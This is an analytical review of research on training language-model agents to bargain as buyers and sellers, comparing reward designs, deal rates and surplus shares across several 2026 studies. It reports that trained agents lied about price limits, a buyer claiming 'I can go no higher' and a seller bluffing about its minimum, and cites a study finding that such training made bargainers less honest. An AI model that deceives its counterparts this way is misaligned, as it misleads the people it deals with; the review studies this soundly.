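The trained buyer opens at $10, less than half the seller's cost. The seller answers that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25 and says this is still under its budget, revealing that it could pay more. The seller, which would have made $1.76 at that price, asks for $35. The buyer offers $30 and adds, "I can go no higher." The seller accepts. The buyer gains $26, or 79% of the surplus, and the seller gains $6.76.

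The buyer's last statement was false, since it could have gone $26 higher. The lie probably helped, because the seller noted in its private reasoning before accepting that the buyer had capped its offer at $30. The reward doesn't account for the lie, because the program checks only the price and the format. If the seller had called the bluff, the buyer could have raised its offer without a penalty for lying.

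Liu and colleagues present the line as a pressure tactic and don't count how often their buyer makes false claims, so a single transcript can't show that training made it less honest. The untrained seller also bluffed when it named $30 as its minimum. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) provides better evidence because it trained bargaining models for their own gain and compared their honesty before and after. The trained side, whether buyer or seller, bargained harder and became less honest. Nothing in the reward favoured deception, and the training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, which Liu and colleagues did not use.

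### The trained buyer against other sellers

In the main test, each buyer negotiated four times for each of the 128 held-out products. Liu and colleagues then replaced the Qwen3 seller with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning, which their buyer had never negotiated with. They also tested the Qwen3 seller with three personalities: one that begs for a better price at every turn, one that insults and threatens the buyer, and one that refuses almost everything.

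The table compares the trained buyer with its untrained version and with GPT-5.4 as a buyer.

| Seller | Reward, trained | Reward, untrained | Reward, GPT-5.4 | Deal rate, trained | Deal rate, untrained | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, as in training | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 | 92.0% | 73.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 | 75.0% | 60.5% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3, begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 | 76.6% | 59.4% | 89.3% |
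| Qwen3, insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.227 | 73.2% | 35.4% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3, unyielding | 0.117 | −0.369 | 0.026 | 40.0% | 0.8% | 6.6% |

Against the seller used in training, the buyer's surplus share rose from 0.24 to 0.84, and its deal rate also rose. GPT-5.4 closed as many deals as the trained buyer but captured only 0.44 of the surplus in them. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which are more than 20 times the size of the trained buyer, earned even less than GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on the task matters far more than size. Their conclusion is fair for this task, although none of the larger models had been trained on it.

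The trade-off appears when GPT-5.4 is the seller. The trained buyer failed to close a quarter of its deals, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer failed to close fewer than one in ten. The 16-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning closed the most deals, 92.6%, but earned a reward of only 0.122. The trained buyer still closed more deals with GPT-5.4 than its untrained version did, though the gain was smaller than with the familiar seller.

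The figures for this test contain an error. The trained buyer's reward and surplus share are both listed as 0.408, but the reward counts failed negotiations as zero and the share is supposed to leave them out. Since 75% of negotiations ended in a deal, the two can't be equal. Either the reward is about 0.31, or the buyer's share in completed deals is about 0.54.

The second explanation is more likely. For three of the other buyers in this test, the reward is almost exactly the surplus share minus the rate of budget violations, as it would be if both averages included the failures. GPT-5.4 would then have captured about 0.20 of the surplus per deal as a buyer, so even if it had closed every deal, it would have earned less than half as much as the trained buyer. Under the first explanation, the trained buyer still leads, by 0.31 to 0.17.

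Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the buyer learned general strategies and not just the weaknesses of one seller. The data mostly support this interpretation. The trained buyer's reward fell by nearly half when GPT-5.4 was the seller, but so did GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer, which suggests that GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller. The trained buyer earned 1.9 times as much as GPT-5.4 did against the familiar seller and 2.2 times as much against the new one.

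The three personalities are a weaker test of the same thing, because they run on the same model the buyer had practised on. That may be why the trained buyer closed 40% of its deals with unyielding sellers when GPT-5.4 closed under 7%. The size of its lead is also uncertain. In the main text, the trained buyer's surplus share with unyielding sellers is eight times GPT-5.4's, but GPT-5.4's share is higher in the fuller results in the appendix, which reduces the lead to four times. With insulting sellers, the lead falls from more than three times to about two. The table above uses the appendix figures.

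Liu and colleagues also suggest that "artificial empathy" makes general-purpose models do poorly with begging sellers. That doesn't fit GPT-5.4, whose reward was 0.402 with ordinary sellers and 0.380 with begging ones. It does poorly with begging sellers because it concedes a lot to every seller. Begging lowered the trained buyer's deal rate by 15 points and GPT-5.4's by less than 3.

Under pressure, the buyer improved most clearly at keeping to its budget. Before training, it exceeded its limit in 32% of negotiations with GPT-5.4 and 37% with unyielding sellers. After training, those rates fell to 0% and 1.2%. A company that let an agent spend its money might value this more than the better prices.

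### What the seller is left with

Liu and colleagues say the results confirm that reinforcement learning does more than model size to resolve the negotiator's dilemma. The claim is well supported for the buyer, which earns more with every seller tested and closes no fewer deals with the seller it trained against. But much of the buyer's gain comes at the seller's expense.

With the training seller, multiplying each deal rate by each side's share gives the split of the available surplus across all negotiations where a deal was possible:

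| Buyer | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Lost to failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18% | 56% | 27% |
| Trained | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 52% | 8% |

Training raised the buyer's share of the surplus by about 60 percentage points. Roughly 19 of those points came from closing deals that would otherwise have failed, and the other 41 came out of the seller's share. The trained buyer created no more value than GPT-5.4 did and only divided that value differently.

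With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the total itself was smaller. Negotiations failed 25% of the time with the trained buyer, against about 9% with the GPT-5.4 buyer. The seller's average gain with the trained buyer was either less than half or a little over half of its gain with the GPT-5.4 buyer, depending on which of the two readings above is right. GPT-5.4 would be the better buyer for a platform that earns a commission on each sale, or for a regulator interested in both sides.

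A real seller could respond by holding out for more or by training its own agent. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* trains such a seller agent against frozen copies of this buyer.

### Persuasion or just better offers

The explanation of the last training phase rests on two trends. Opening offers fell while the deal rate held, and conversations became longer. Both trends would also appear if the buyer had become better only at choosing prices, not at persuasion. It might open low, raise its offer in well-judged steps and stop near the point where this seller usually gives in. Each message contains a price and some text, and Liu and colleagues never vary one without the other.

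Older results show how much a buyer's pricing alone can raise the deal rate. Xia and colleagues built a buyer whose offers start at half its budget and rise in equal steps towards the full budget. A language model writes a sentence to go with each offer but does not set the price. On products where a deal was possible, this method raised the deal rate of Yi-34B, a Chinese open model, from 34% to 90%. It also raised the rate from 14% to 88% for Phi-2, a small model built for coding that had never been trained to chat and was unlikely to be persuasive.

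Over six rounds, this schedule's first two offers for the cologne would be $28 and about $32.67, on either side of the $30 the trained buyer paid. ChatGPT sold at a loss, but Liu and colleagues' seller can't, so the schedule might do worse against it. But the comparison would be easy to run, and they compare their buyer only with other language models that choose their own prices.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests the value of words more directly, with models bargaining over supply contracts. The researchers repeated the negotiations without messages, so the agents could only exchange numbers and accept or reject them. Agreement and efficiency fell modestly, bargaining took slightly longer, and the buyers' average share hardly changed. These models had no special training in negotiation, so Liu and colleagues' buyer may still have learned to use words more effectively. Liu and colleagues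 could test this by keeping the trained buyer's prices and replacing its messages with a neutral sentence.

The cologne transcript doesn't settle the question. The seller's reasoning mentions the supposed $30 cap, but also a reasonable profit and the risk of losing the sale. The buyer's opening, "Can you sell it for $10? I'm really tight on budget", is close to a copy of an example included in its own prompt to show the message format. In that example, a customer who is tight on budget asks to buy a $15 apple for $10. A $10 offer is a modest discount on the apple but very aggressive for a $70 cologne, so this opening may come as much from the prompt as from any strategy the buyer discovered.

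### No human sellers

Every seller in these tests is a language model given much the same instructions. The 2017 agents also seemed excellent until they negotiated with people, and this buyer shares some of the habits that hurt them, such as extreme first demands and slow concessions. Its one advantage over them is that it does concede. It tripled its offer for the cologne in three turns, whereas the earlier agents tended to repeat themselves.

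How a human seller would react is hard to guess. Someone selling the cologne would see a profit of $6.76 on a cost of $23.24 and wouldn't know that the buyer had kept $26, so the final price might seem acceptable. The $10 opening offer is riskier, because a person might stop replying, while the simulated seller politely names another figure.

The closest thing to human evidence on these products is a pilot by Xia and colleagues, in which one of the researchers played the buyer for 20 products, with ChatGPT as the seller. The researcher opened at 69% of the budget on average and closed 5 of the 14 valid negotiations in which a deal was possible. ChatGPT, playing the buyer against another copy of itself, opened at 91% and closed 9 of 17. If the whole surplus on each product counts as 1, the researcher's five deals earned 1.11 in total and ChatGPT's nine earned 0.25. With one person and so few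 deals, the pilot shows only that a human buyer can also earn more from fewer deals. Because the human was the buyer, it doesn't show what human sellers would accept from Liu and colleagues' buyer.

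## Imitation and reinforcement learning pulling in opposite directions

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning made a buyer much tougher. The same month, Bergemann and colleagues reported that their models learned to hold out for good prices by imitating a stronger model, but that reinforcement learning then undid most of what they had learned.

The simulated market combines the Amazon products in Liu and colleagues' dataset with the Craigslist listings that He and colleagues collected. The seller posts a price, the buyer responds, and the two take turns for up to ten rounds. In each turn, an agent can issue up to three commands. It can make a binding offer, answer one, send a non-binding message, look up the item's highest and lowest past prices, or quit.

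The program draws the seller's limit at random from between 60% and 90% of the lowest past price, and the buyer's from between 40% of the lowest past price and slightly above the highest. For a Dyson hair dryer that has sold for between $365 and $430, the seller's limit is between $219 and $329 and the buyer's is between $146 and $436. Neither side can work out the other's limit from the list price, which a seller could do in Liu and colleagues' setup.

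Bergemann and colleagues measure how often an agent accepts a price beyond its own limit, what share of the surplus it gets, and how often it reaches a deal. When the seller's limit is above the buyer's, any deal is a loss for at least one of them.

### A tournament of untrained models

Before training anything, the researchers had five general-purpose models negotiate with each other and themselves, in both roles, over the same 600 products, making 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. The table covers the 400 products on which both sides could gain. The researchers rank the models by the table's "expected share", which is the surplus share multiplied by the deal rate.

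| Model | Buyer: surplus share | Buyer: deal rate | Buyer: expected share | Seller: surplus share | Seller: deal rate | Seller: expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
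| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |

The buyers rank in the same order on price and on deals closed, with OpenAI's o3 first and Gemini 2.5 Flash last on both. If every agent faced the same fixed trade-off between price and deals, the buyers who got better prices would have closed fewer deals.

The earlier worked example showed the trade-off for a single buyer choosing how much to demand, with everything else held constant. Models also differ in skill, and a more skilled negotiator can get a better price at the same risk of no deal. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. But o3 then gave up 55% of its remaining profit in each round, the fastest rate of any seller. A very high opening price leaves room for large concessions, so the seller can still reach a price that a reluctant buyer will accept.

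Two tough negotiators can still reach deals. When o3 played both sides, 99.3% of negotiations ended in a deal, compared with about 17% when the selfish agents that Chawla and colleagues trained played against copies of themselves.

Bergemann and colleagues describe Flash as accommodating because, as a buyer, it gave up 67% of the remaining room between its offer and its limit in each round. They argue that it revealed how much it would pay before the seller had to find out. This explains Flash's poor prices better than its lost deals. It may have lost deals because a buyer that concedes quickly soon has little left to offer. A buyer with a $100 limit that opens at $60 and concedes at Flash's rate reaches about $96 after two concessions. At o3's rate of 47%, it would be at about $89, with room for several more moves. However, the researchers calculated these rates only from completed deals,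 so they don't show how Flash conceded in the negotiations that failed.

Some of the trade-off remained. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded most slowly, took the second-highest share and had the lowest deal rate. It still earned far more overall than GPT-4.1, which closed more deals. The trade-off is clearer in the supply-contract experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. GPT-4o mini failed to reach a deal 15.4% of the time, but its expected profit as a buyer was $2,782, against $2,059 for the newer GPT-5.2. Across models, better terms can come with either more deals or fewer.

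Some of o3's success as a negotiator came at sellers' expense, which the table doesn't show. On the 200 products with no possible gain, sellers sold to o3 at a loss 5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time. As the buyer, o3 almost never exceeded its own limit.

### What imitation taught

Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, negotiate with itself. They then split the dialogues into single turns and trained the Qwen models to reproduce each turn, including R1's private reasoning, from the conversation up to that point.

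In the second stage, the models negotiated with GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller, and the researchers used GRPO to update them. They tested each version on 400 products with possible gains, first against GPT-4.1 and then against o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that neither Qwen model had trained against.

The deal rates and surplus shares below are the researchers' figures. Multiplying the two gives the expected share. (The product is slightly too high, by little more than a point at most, because the deal rate includes a few losing deals.)

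| Model and role | Stage | GPT-4.1: deal rate | GPT-4.1: surplus share | GPT-4.1: expected share | o3-mini: deal rate | o3-mini: surplus share | o3-mini: expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | Untrained | 70.0% | 22.4% | 15.7% | 66.8% | 11.2% | 7.4% |
| 8B buyer | Imitation | 86.3% | 40.8% | 35.2% | 79.3% | 36.1% | 28.6% |
| 8B buyer | Then RL | 69.8% | 20.4% | 14.2% | 69.5% | 11.6% | 8.1% |
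| 8B seller | Untrained | 80.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 70.3% | 24.8% | 17.4% |
| 8B seller | Imitation | 70.3% | 60.6% | 42.5% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 36.6% |
| 8B seller | Then RL | 78.3% | 31.7% | 24.8% | 68.5% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
| 14B buyer | Untrained | 97.3% | 23.3% | 22.7% | 95.3% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| 14B buyer | Imitation | 71.8% | 44.8% | 32.1% | 64.3% | 36.8% | 23.7% |
| 14B buyer | Then RL | 95.5% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 93.5% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
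| 14B seller | Untrained | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 94.5% | 33.2% | 31.4% |
| 14B seller | Imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 28.6% | 41.0% | 61.0% | 25.0% |
| 14B seller | Then RL | 99.0% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 95.5% | 37.8% | 36.1% |

Imitation raised the surplus share in all eight comparisons, by 18 to 40 percentage points. In 2017, imitation produced an agent that compromised too readily, and reinforcement learning made it tougher. Here the imitated model was a hard bargainer, so imitation produced the tough agent.

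The larger model's gains came with fewer deals. Against GPT-4.1, the 14B seller's deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. At its new share of 58%, it would have needed a deal rate of about 66% to earn as much as it had before any training. But for the 14B buyer, the better prices more than made up for the lost deals.

The 8B buyer improved on both measures. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that it started out too weak to bargain coherently, so copying R1 helped it close more deals and get better prices. (Their discussion gives this buyer's starting deal rates as 53.5% and 57.0%, but the improvements they report match the higher figures in the table.) Liao and colleagues had seen something similar when GPT-3.5 began with a very low deal rate.

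The skills carried over to negotiations with o3-mini, and they helped most with cheap items. When the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth, the untrained 8B model captured 1.8% of the surplus from o3-mini. After imitation it captured 31.5%, not far below its share on expensive items. The researchers conclude that the models learned to scale their offers to an item's value rather than merely memorising prices from R1's dialogues.

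### What reinforcement learning undid

Reinforcement learning raised the 14B seller's deal rate to 99.0% and lowered its surplus share to 40.2%, almost exactly where it had started. The other versions also returned to within a few points of the untrained models. The advantage on cheap items disappeared too, with the 8B buyer's surplus share against o3-mini on the cheapest fifth of items falling back from 31.5% to 6.9%.

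Compared with the imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised the expected share only for the 14B seller, by about 11 points against either opponent. It lowered the expected share in the other six comparisons. For the 14B buyer, the extra deals did not make up for the worse prices. For the 8B seller, the deal rate against GPT-4.1 rose by 8 points, but the surplus share fell by nearly half. For the 8B buyer, both the deal rate and the surplus share fell.

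These changes are too large for the choice of test products to explain. With 400 negotiations per result, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 7 points in the deal rate.

Bergemann and colleagues summarise the two stages as learning to hold out for good terms and then learning to close the deal. That summary fits the 14B model well but not the 8B buyer, whose deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 86.3% to 69.8% during the second stage.

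### The reward and its four parts

The reward for each negotiation was:

R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

- **Parsing** is the fraction of the agent's messages that contain a readable command.
- **Execution** is the fraction of those commands that run without an error.
- **Consistency** starts at 1 and loses half a point for each of two lapses: accepting a deal worse than one the agent rejected earlier, and offering the other side worse terms than it has already refused.
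- **Utility** is the agent's surplus share, or zero if there is no deal or the price is beyond the agent's own limit.

An agent that makes no mistakes scores 1.5 if it walks away and 1.9 if it closes a deal for 40% of the surplus. When all eight attempts in a GRPO group earn full marks on the first three parts of the score, those marks cancel out and only utility affects the update.

The utility part gives zero to both a sensible refusal and a losing deal. Consistency doesn't separate them either, since an agent can make an orderly series of offers and still sell below cost. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the second-stage results to this flaw. In their account, only closing a deal can earn anything, so training pushed the models towards closing, even at bad prices.

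Suppose no gain is possible on a product, and six of eight attempts end in a refusal and two in a losing deal. All eight score zero for utility, so this part of the reward provides no training signal. If losing deals scored −1 instead, the refusals would get an advantage of +0.58 and the losing deals −1.73, and the update would make losing deals less likely.

The 8B seller's results on such products fit the explanation. Before training, it made 16 losing deals in 400 negotiations with GPT-4.1. Imitation cut these to 2, and reinforcement learning brought them back to 16. Against o3-mini, the numbers were 16, 1 and 26. The researchers take the higher final number against o3-mini as a sign that an unfamiliar opponent makes the habit worse. Chance could explain the difference between 16 and 26, though certainly not the rise from 1 to 26.

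Even here, the reward can't be the whole cause, because it scores a losing deal and no deal both at zero and so gives the agent no reason to prefer the losing deal. The preference for closing must have spread from other products, where a deal earns a positive reward. The 14B seller, trained on the same reward, made at most one losing deal in 400 against either opponent.

### What the explanation leaves out

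The explanation works less well for products with a possible gain, where most of the damage occurred. On these products, a walkaway scores zero and a good deal scores more than a poor one, so the average utility reward is the expected share in the table. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B buyer averaged 0.35 per negotiation after imitation and 0.14 after reinforcement learning. A reward based on surplus should have favoured the buyer that averaged 0.35. In Liu and colleagues' training, a walkaway also scored zero, and the buyer's surplus share rose.

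The 14B seller is the exception, because it had been walking away from too many profitable deals. It earned more by closing nearly all of them on poorer terms, so ordinary reward maximisation explains the change.

Sharing one set of weights between the two roles might explain what happened to the 14B buyer. The seller had a lot to gain from becoming more accommodating, and the same change could have made the buyer more accommodating too. Averaged over both roles, the 14B model's expected share against GPT-4.1 was 30.4% both before and after reinforcement learning. But the 8B model got worse in both roles, and its average fell from 38.9% to 19.5%.

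The other parts of the reward may have mattered more than the researchers' explanation suggests. A buyer that rejects $40 and later accepts $42 loses 0.25 for inconsistency, the same as giving up a quarter of the surplus. A buyer that takes the first acceptable offer avoids this risk. Long negotiations were also risky, because the program ended any conversation that outgrew the space available for training and set the whole reward to zero, whereas a clean walkaway could earn 1.5. This happened in about 3% of negotiations at first, and less often as the agents learned to finish sooner.

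Assuming that 65% of the training products allowed a gain, the 8B model's total reward could have risen despite its worse bargaining only if the first three parts of the reward improved by more than about 0.13 per negotiation. This is possible, since those parts together contribute up to 1.5. A breakdown of the reward before and after the second stage would show whether they improved that much.

The final models are also oddly similar to the untrained ones. Training penalized drift from the imitation-trained model ten times as strongly for the 8B model as for the 14B, yet the 8B model moved just as far back toward its untrained behavior. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mainly restored abilities that the fine-tuning had damaged, as measured on problems unlike those in training. That could describe the 14B seller,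 which recovered its ability to close deals, but not the 8B buyer, which had not lost that ability.

The researchers' description of the reinforcement learning run also seems inconsistent with the results after imitation. They report that in the first 20 steps the agent learned to write valid commands and rarely negotiated successfully. Between steps 20 and 40, the rate at which it broke its own limit fell from over 30% to under 5%. But after imitation alone, the models already closed between 41% and 86% of the deals in testing and broke their own limits in roughly 1% of negotiations or fewer. Different test conditions may account for some of this gap. Still, the description fits a beginner better than a model that had already learned from R1, which leaves some doubt about how much of the imitation training carried over into reinforcement learning.

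### Proposed remedies

Bergemann and colleagues propose three changes. The first is a penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit, so that refusing a losing deal scores better than accepting it. Liu and colleagues had already used a similar penalty successfully.

Question-answering research supports the same idea. In *TruthRL* (2025), GRPO training soon almost eliminated admissions of ignorance when they scored −1, the same as wrong answers. When they scored 0 instead, the model kept admitting ignorance some of the time. But *KARL* (2026) reports that a similar reward with three fixed levels led models to abstain so often early in training that they never learned to answer. On a question the model always gets wrong, an abstention scores higher than every answer in the group.

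This is less of a risk for a negotiator, which can avoid the penalty by comparing the offer with its own limit, without refusing every uncertain deal. The larger problem is that after imitation, the 14B model made hardly any losing deals in either role, so a penalty for them would have done little to preserve the buyer's 44.8% surplus share.

The second proposal is to train against several models, or against earlier versions of the agent, to keep it from specialising in one opponent. This is sensible in general, but specialisation doesn't look like the main fault here, because the results against o3-mini showed the same pattern as those against GPT-4.1. The third proposal is to teach agents to respect their limits before rewarding them for surplus. This might help the 8B seller, but the 14B model already respected its limits and still lost the good prices it had been getting.

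Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers had an even stronger reason to close. Their reward was the seller's own utility, with −0.3 for no deal, and they were trained with GRPO without an imitation stage. At the standard learning rate, the trained 12B and 31B sellers still got better terms than their untrained versions in deals that both versions closed, by about 0.07 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pressure to close therefore doesn't have to push terms back down, at least when a contract has seven to ten terms to trade.

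The gain also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Tripling it raised the 4.5B seller's improvement in overall score from 0.023 to 0.089. Bergemann and colleagues list one learning rate for each model size, so another setting might have preserved more of what the models learned from imitation.

They describe their training work as a pilot study and a proof of concept. It covers two model sizes, one algorithm and one training opponent, and both test opponents are OpenAI models. Tabacof and Joglekar found that when they trained their smallest seller at ten times the standard learning rate, it improved mostly against the test buyer from the same model family as its training buyers. Bergemann and colleagues' experiments included no people, so it is unknown whether human buyers would accept the prices the imitation-trained sellers held out for.

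The study also has no model that skipped imitating R1 and was trained only with reinforcement learning. If such a model reached the same deal rates and surplus shares as the two-stage model, the likely cause would be the reward or the training method. If it instead bargained better than the untrained model, the transition between the two stages would be worth examining.

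## A seller that can turn to another buyer

Liu and colleagues' buyer had no other seller to go to, so a failed negotiation earned it nothing. Many real sellers can try another buyer, which makes losing the first one less costly. Suppose a seller has a stroller bag that cost it $18.75. If the first buyer leaves, the seller has a 60% chance of selling the bag to a second buyer for $30. The lowest price it should accept from the first buyer is:

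- without a second buyer: $18.75
- with a second buyer: $18.75 + 0.6 × ($30 − $18.75) = $25.50

Negotiation researchers call this fallback the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, a term from Roger Fisher and William Ury's 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, defines a BATNA's value as the most a party could get outside the current negotiation. A rational negotiator refuses any deal worth less than that, and may also refuse one worth exactly as much, to avoid the effort or risk.

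A second buyer also changes how hard the seller should push. Suppose the first buyer has offered $26 and might go up to $32, but might also leave. Accepting gains the seller $7.25, and a sale at $32 gains $13.25. If there is no other buyer, holding out for $32 beats accepting only if it works more than 55% of the time. A fallback worth $6.75 lowers that threshold to 8%. A seller with a good alternative should therefore lose more of its first buyers, though it may still sell the bag.

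### Three buyers and seven messages

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a July 2026 study by four members of Liu's team and a fifth researcher, trained a seller to bargain with three buyers at once. The seller started as an untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the buyers were frozen copies of the buyer from the earlier study. The products came from the same Amazon dataset.

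The three buyers have budgets of 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price, in random order. All three have to open with a bid of 25–30% of the list price, so that the seller learns little about their budgets from the first bids. The seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. Buyers can't see each other's conversations. A buyer's bid stays open until that buyer quits or has received three messages, so the seller can return to a bid it passed over.

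For a cost s, a list price L and a deal at price p, the reward is:

- (p − s) / (L − s), up to a maximum of 1, for a deal at or above cost
- 0 for no deal
- −1 for breaking a rule, such as offering to sell below cost or writing to a buyer who has left

The choice of L matters because it gives the seller a reason to look for the richest buyer. In one test negotiation over the stroller bag, the list price is $34.99 and the buyers' budgets are $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. The poorest buyer can't cover the seller's cost. Selling to the middle buyer earns a reward of at most 0.44, while selling to the richest can earn the full 1. If the reward had been the seller's share of the surplus with whichever buyer it chose, selling to the middle buyer for its whole budget would also have scored 1.

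### Closing first, better prices later

The training compared eight attempts at each product, as GRPO does. It used a variant called CISPO, which caps how much any single token can count in an update.

Over the first 12 of 72 updates, the seller learned not to sell at a loss. The share of negotiations that ended in a below-cost offer or sale fell from about 25% to 0.5%. Between updates 12 and 30, the deal rate rose from about 46% to 62%, but prices stayed close to cost and the seller approached fewer buyers. After update 30, it approached more buyers again, and its average gain per deal rose from about 15% to 68% of the gap between cost and list price. The share of its deals that went to the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97%.

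Liu and colleagues' buyer went through these stages in a different order, first demanding better prices, then losing deals and later recovering them. The difference is probably due to the opponents. The buyer practised on an untrained seller that often accepted low offers, while the seller practised on buyers that had already learned to hold out. The seller therefore had more to gain at first from closing any deal.

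The stroller bag shows what changed. Before training, the seller wrote only to one buyer, asked for $22, came down to $20 and accepted $19, a gain of 25 cents. Another buyer in that negotiation had a budget of $40.11 and never got a message. The trained seller asked all three buyers for the full list price. Two of them barely moved, but the third went from $10.45 to $18 and then $32.50, and the seller accepted. (It had told buyers that it couldn't go below $34.99, a bluff like the cologne buyer's.)

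Choosing the right buyer can also create value, while demanding a higher price from a single buyer cannot. Selling the bag to the buyer with $38.37 created a joint gain of $19.62, while selling it to the buyer with $25.83 would have created $7.08.

### Against general-purpose models

The researchers tested each seller twice on each of 128 new products. "Gain per deal" is the share of the gap between cost and list price that the seller captured in completed deals.

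| Seller | Deal rate | Gain per deal | Reward | Buyers approached | Deals with richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 82.8% | 0.700 | 0.580 | 2.47 | 99.5% |
| Untrained | 35.5% | 0.048 | −0.151 | 2.39 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 0.181 | 0.123 | 2.94 | 38.2% |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | 63.8% | 0.128 | 0.077 | 2.20 | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 53.9% | 0.192 | −0.041 | 2.38 | 35.5% |

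Training improved both the deal rate and the gain per deal. Among the 12 untrained models the researchers tested, those that closed more deals also tended to gain more per deal, with a correlation of about 0.6. This doesn't support the researchers' claim that untrained models close more deals only by accepting lower prices.

The researchers emphasise the choice of buyer. GPT-5.1 approached nearly all the buyers but sold to the richest in only 38% of its deals. Since the poorest buyer often can't cover the cost, picking at random between the other two would select the richest more often. But GPT-5.1 also sold too cheaply when it did choose the richest buyer. Even if it had gained nothing from its other deals, it could have averaged at most 0.181 / 0.382 = 0.47 in its deals with that buyer, well below the trained seller's 0.70.

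The researchers credit the trained seller with asking questions that draw out a buyer's budget. In the stroller bag negotiation, though, it only repeated the list price and waited to see who raised their bid, which a few lines of ordinary software could also do.

### Five buyers and fewer deals

In a second test, the seller had nine messages for five buyers, whose budgets ranged from 40% to 115% of the list price. The buyers were versions of the earlier buyer from three stages of its training, and they chose their own opening bids.

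| Seller | Deal rate | Gain per deal | Reward | Buyers approached | Deals with richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 70.7% | 0.770 | 0.540 | 2.39 | 70.7% |
| Untrained | 73.7% | 0.186 | 0.059 | 1.98 | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 95.1% | 0.421 | 0.400 | 3.83 | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 91.8% | 0.262 | 0.241 | 1.11 | 69.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | 96.0% | 0.313 | 0.300 | 1.51 | 58.0% |

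The trained seller failed to sell in 29% of these negotiations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, but the trained seller still earned more. Even if GPT-5.1 had closed every deal at its gain per deal of 0.421, it would have earned less than the trained seller.

The trained seller earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.1 without reasoning because it got much better prices. Its advantage no longer came from finding the richest buyer, who made the highest first bid 64% of the time when opening bids were unrestricted. GPT-5.1 wrote to hardly more than one buyer per negotiation and still sold to the richest almost as often as the trained seller.

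The researchers call the lower deal rate "strategic selectivity" and say the seller walks away from low-value sales. An unsold product earns nothing in this setup, though walking away would make sense if the seller could sell to another buyer later. Here, a poor bid is worth refusing only while the seller has messages left to seek a better one. With its last message, it should accept any open bid above cost unless a final counter-offer has a good enough chance of being accepted.

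I suspect some of the lost deals came from a habit the seller picked up in training, where one buyer could always pay the full list price. In the five-buyer test, the chance that no buyer can pay full price is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is close to the seller's 29% failure rate. The match may be a coincidence, but comparing failures in negotiations with and without such a buyer would help check. If the seller had closed as many deals as GPT-5.1, and earned GPT-5.1's average gain on the extra ones, its reward would have been about 0.64 instead of 0.54.

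All the buyers in both tests are versions of one trained model, so neither test shows how the seller would do with people.

### Rewards with a minimum acceptable deal

In the multi-buyer reward, a sale below the seller's cost scores worse than no deal, which puts a floor at that cost. The first 12 updates roughly show the floor's effect, as the seller almost stopped offering to sell at a loss but its gain per deal stayed near 0.05. The seller learned from the floor to refuse bad deals, and got better prices only later, from the part of the reward that rises with the price. By the end, the deal rate had more than doubled, so a floor doesn't have to mean fewer deals. However, the study didn't train a version without the floor, so the floor's effect on the number of deals is unknown.

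A floor at cost is enough here because the other buyers are part of the same negotiation. If the seller turns down $20 from one buyer and gets $32 from another, the reward reflects the better choice. When an agent practises with one counterpart at a time, the developer has to build the value of the alternative into the reward.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the agent an alternative to making a deal in a task where the parties have to settle five issues. A deal worth U points to the agent earns a reward of U/50 if U is at least as high as the value of the alternative, and zero otherwise. If the alternative is worth 40 points, a 65-point deal earns 1.3 and a 39-point deal earns zero, the same as walking away.

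This reward makes the agent settle too readily. Suppose the other side offers 45 points and the agent could hold out for 65. If it holds out and fails, it gets its alternative, worth 40, so holding out is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. But the reward for failure is zero, which raises that threshold to 69%. With a 50% chance of success, the agent would learn to take the 45 points, even though holding out would bring an average of 52.5.

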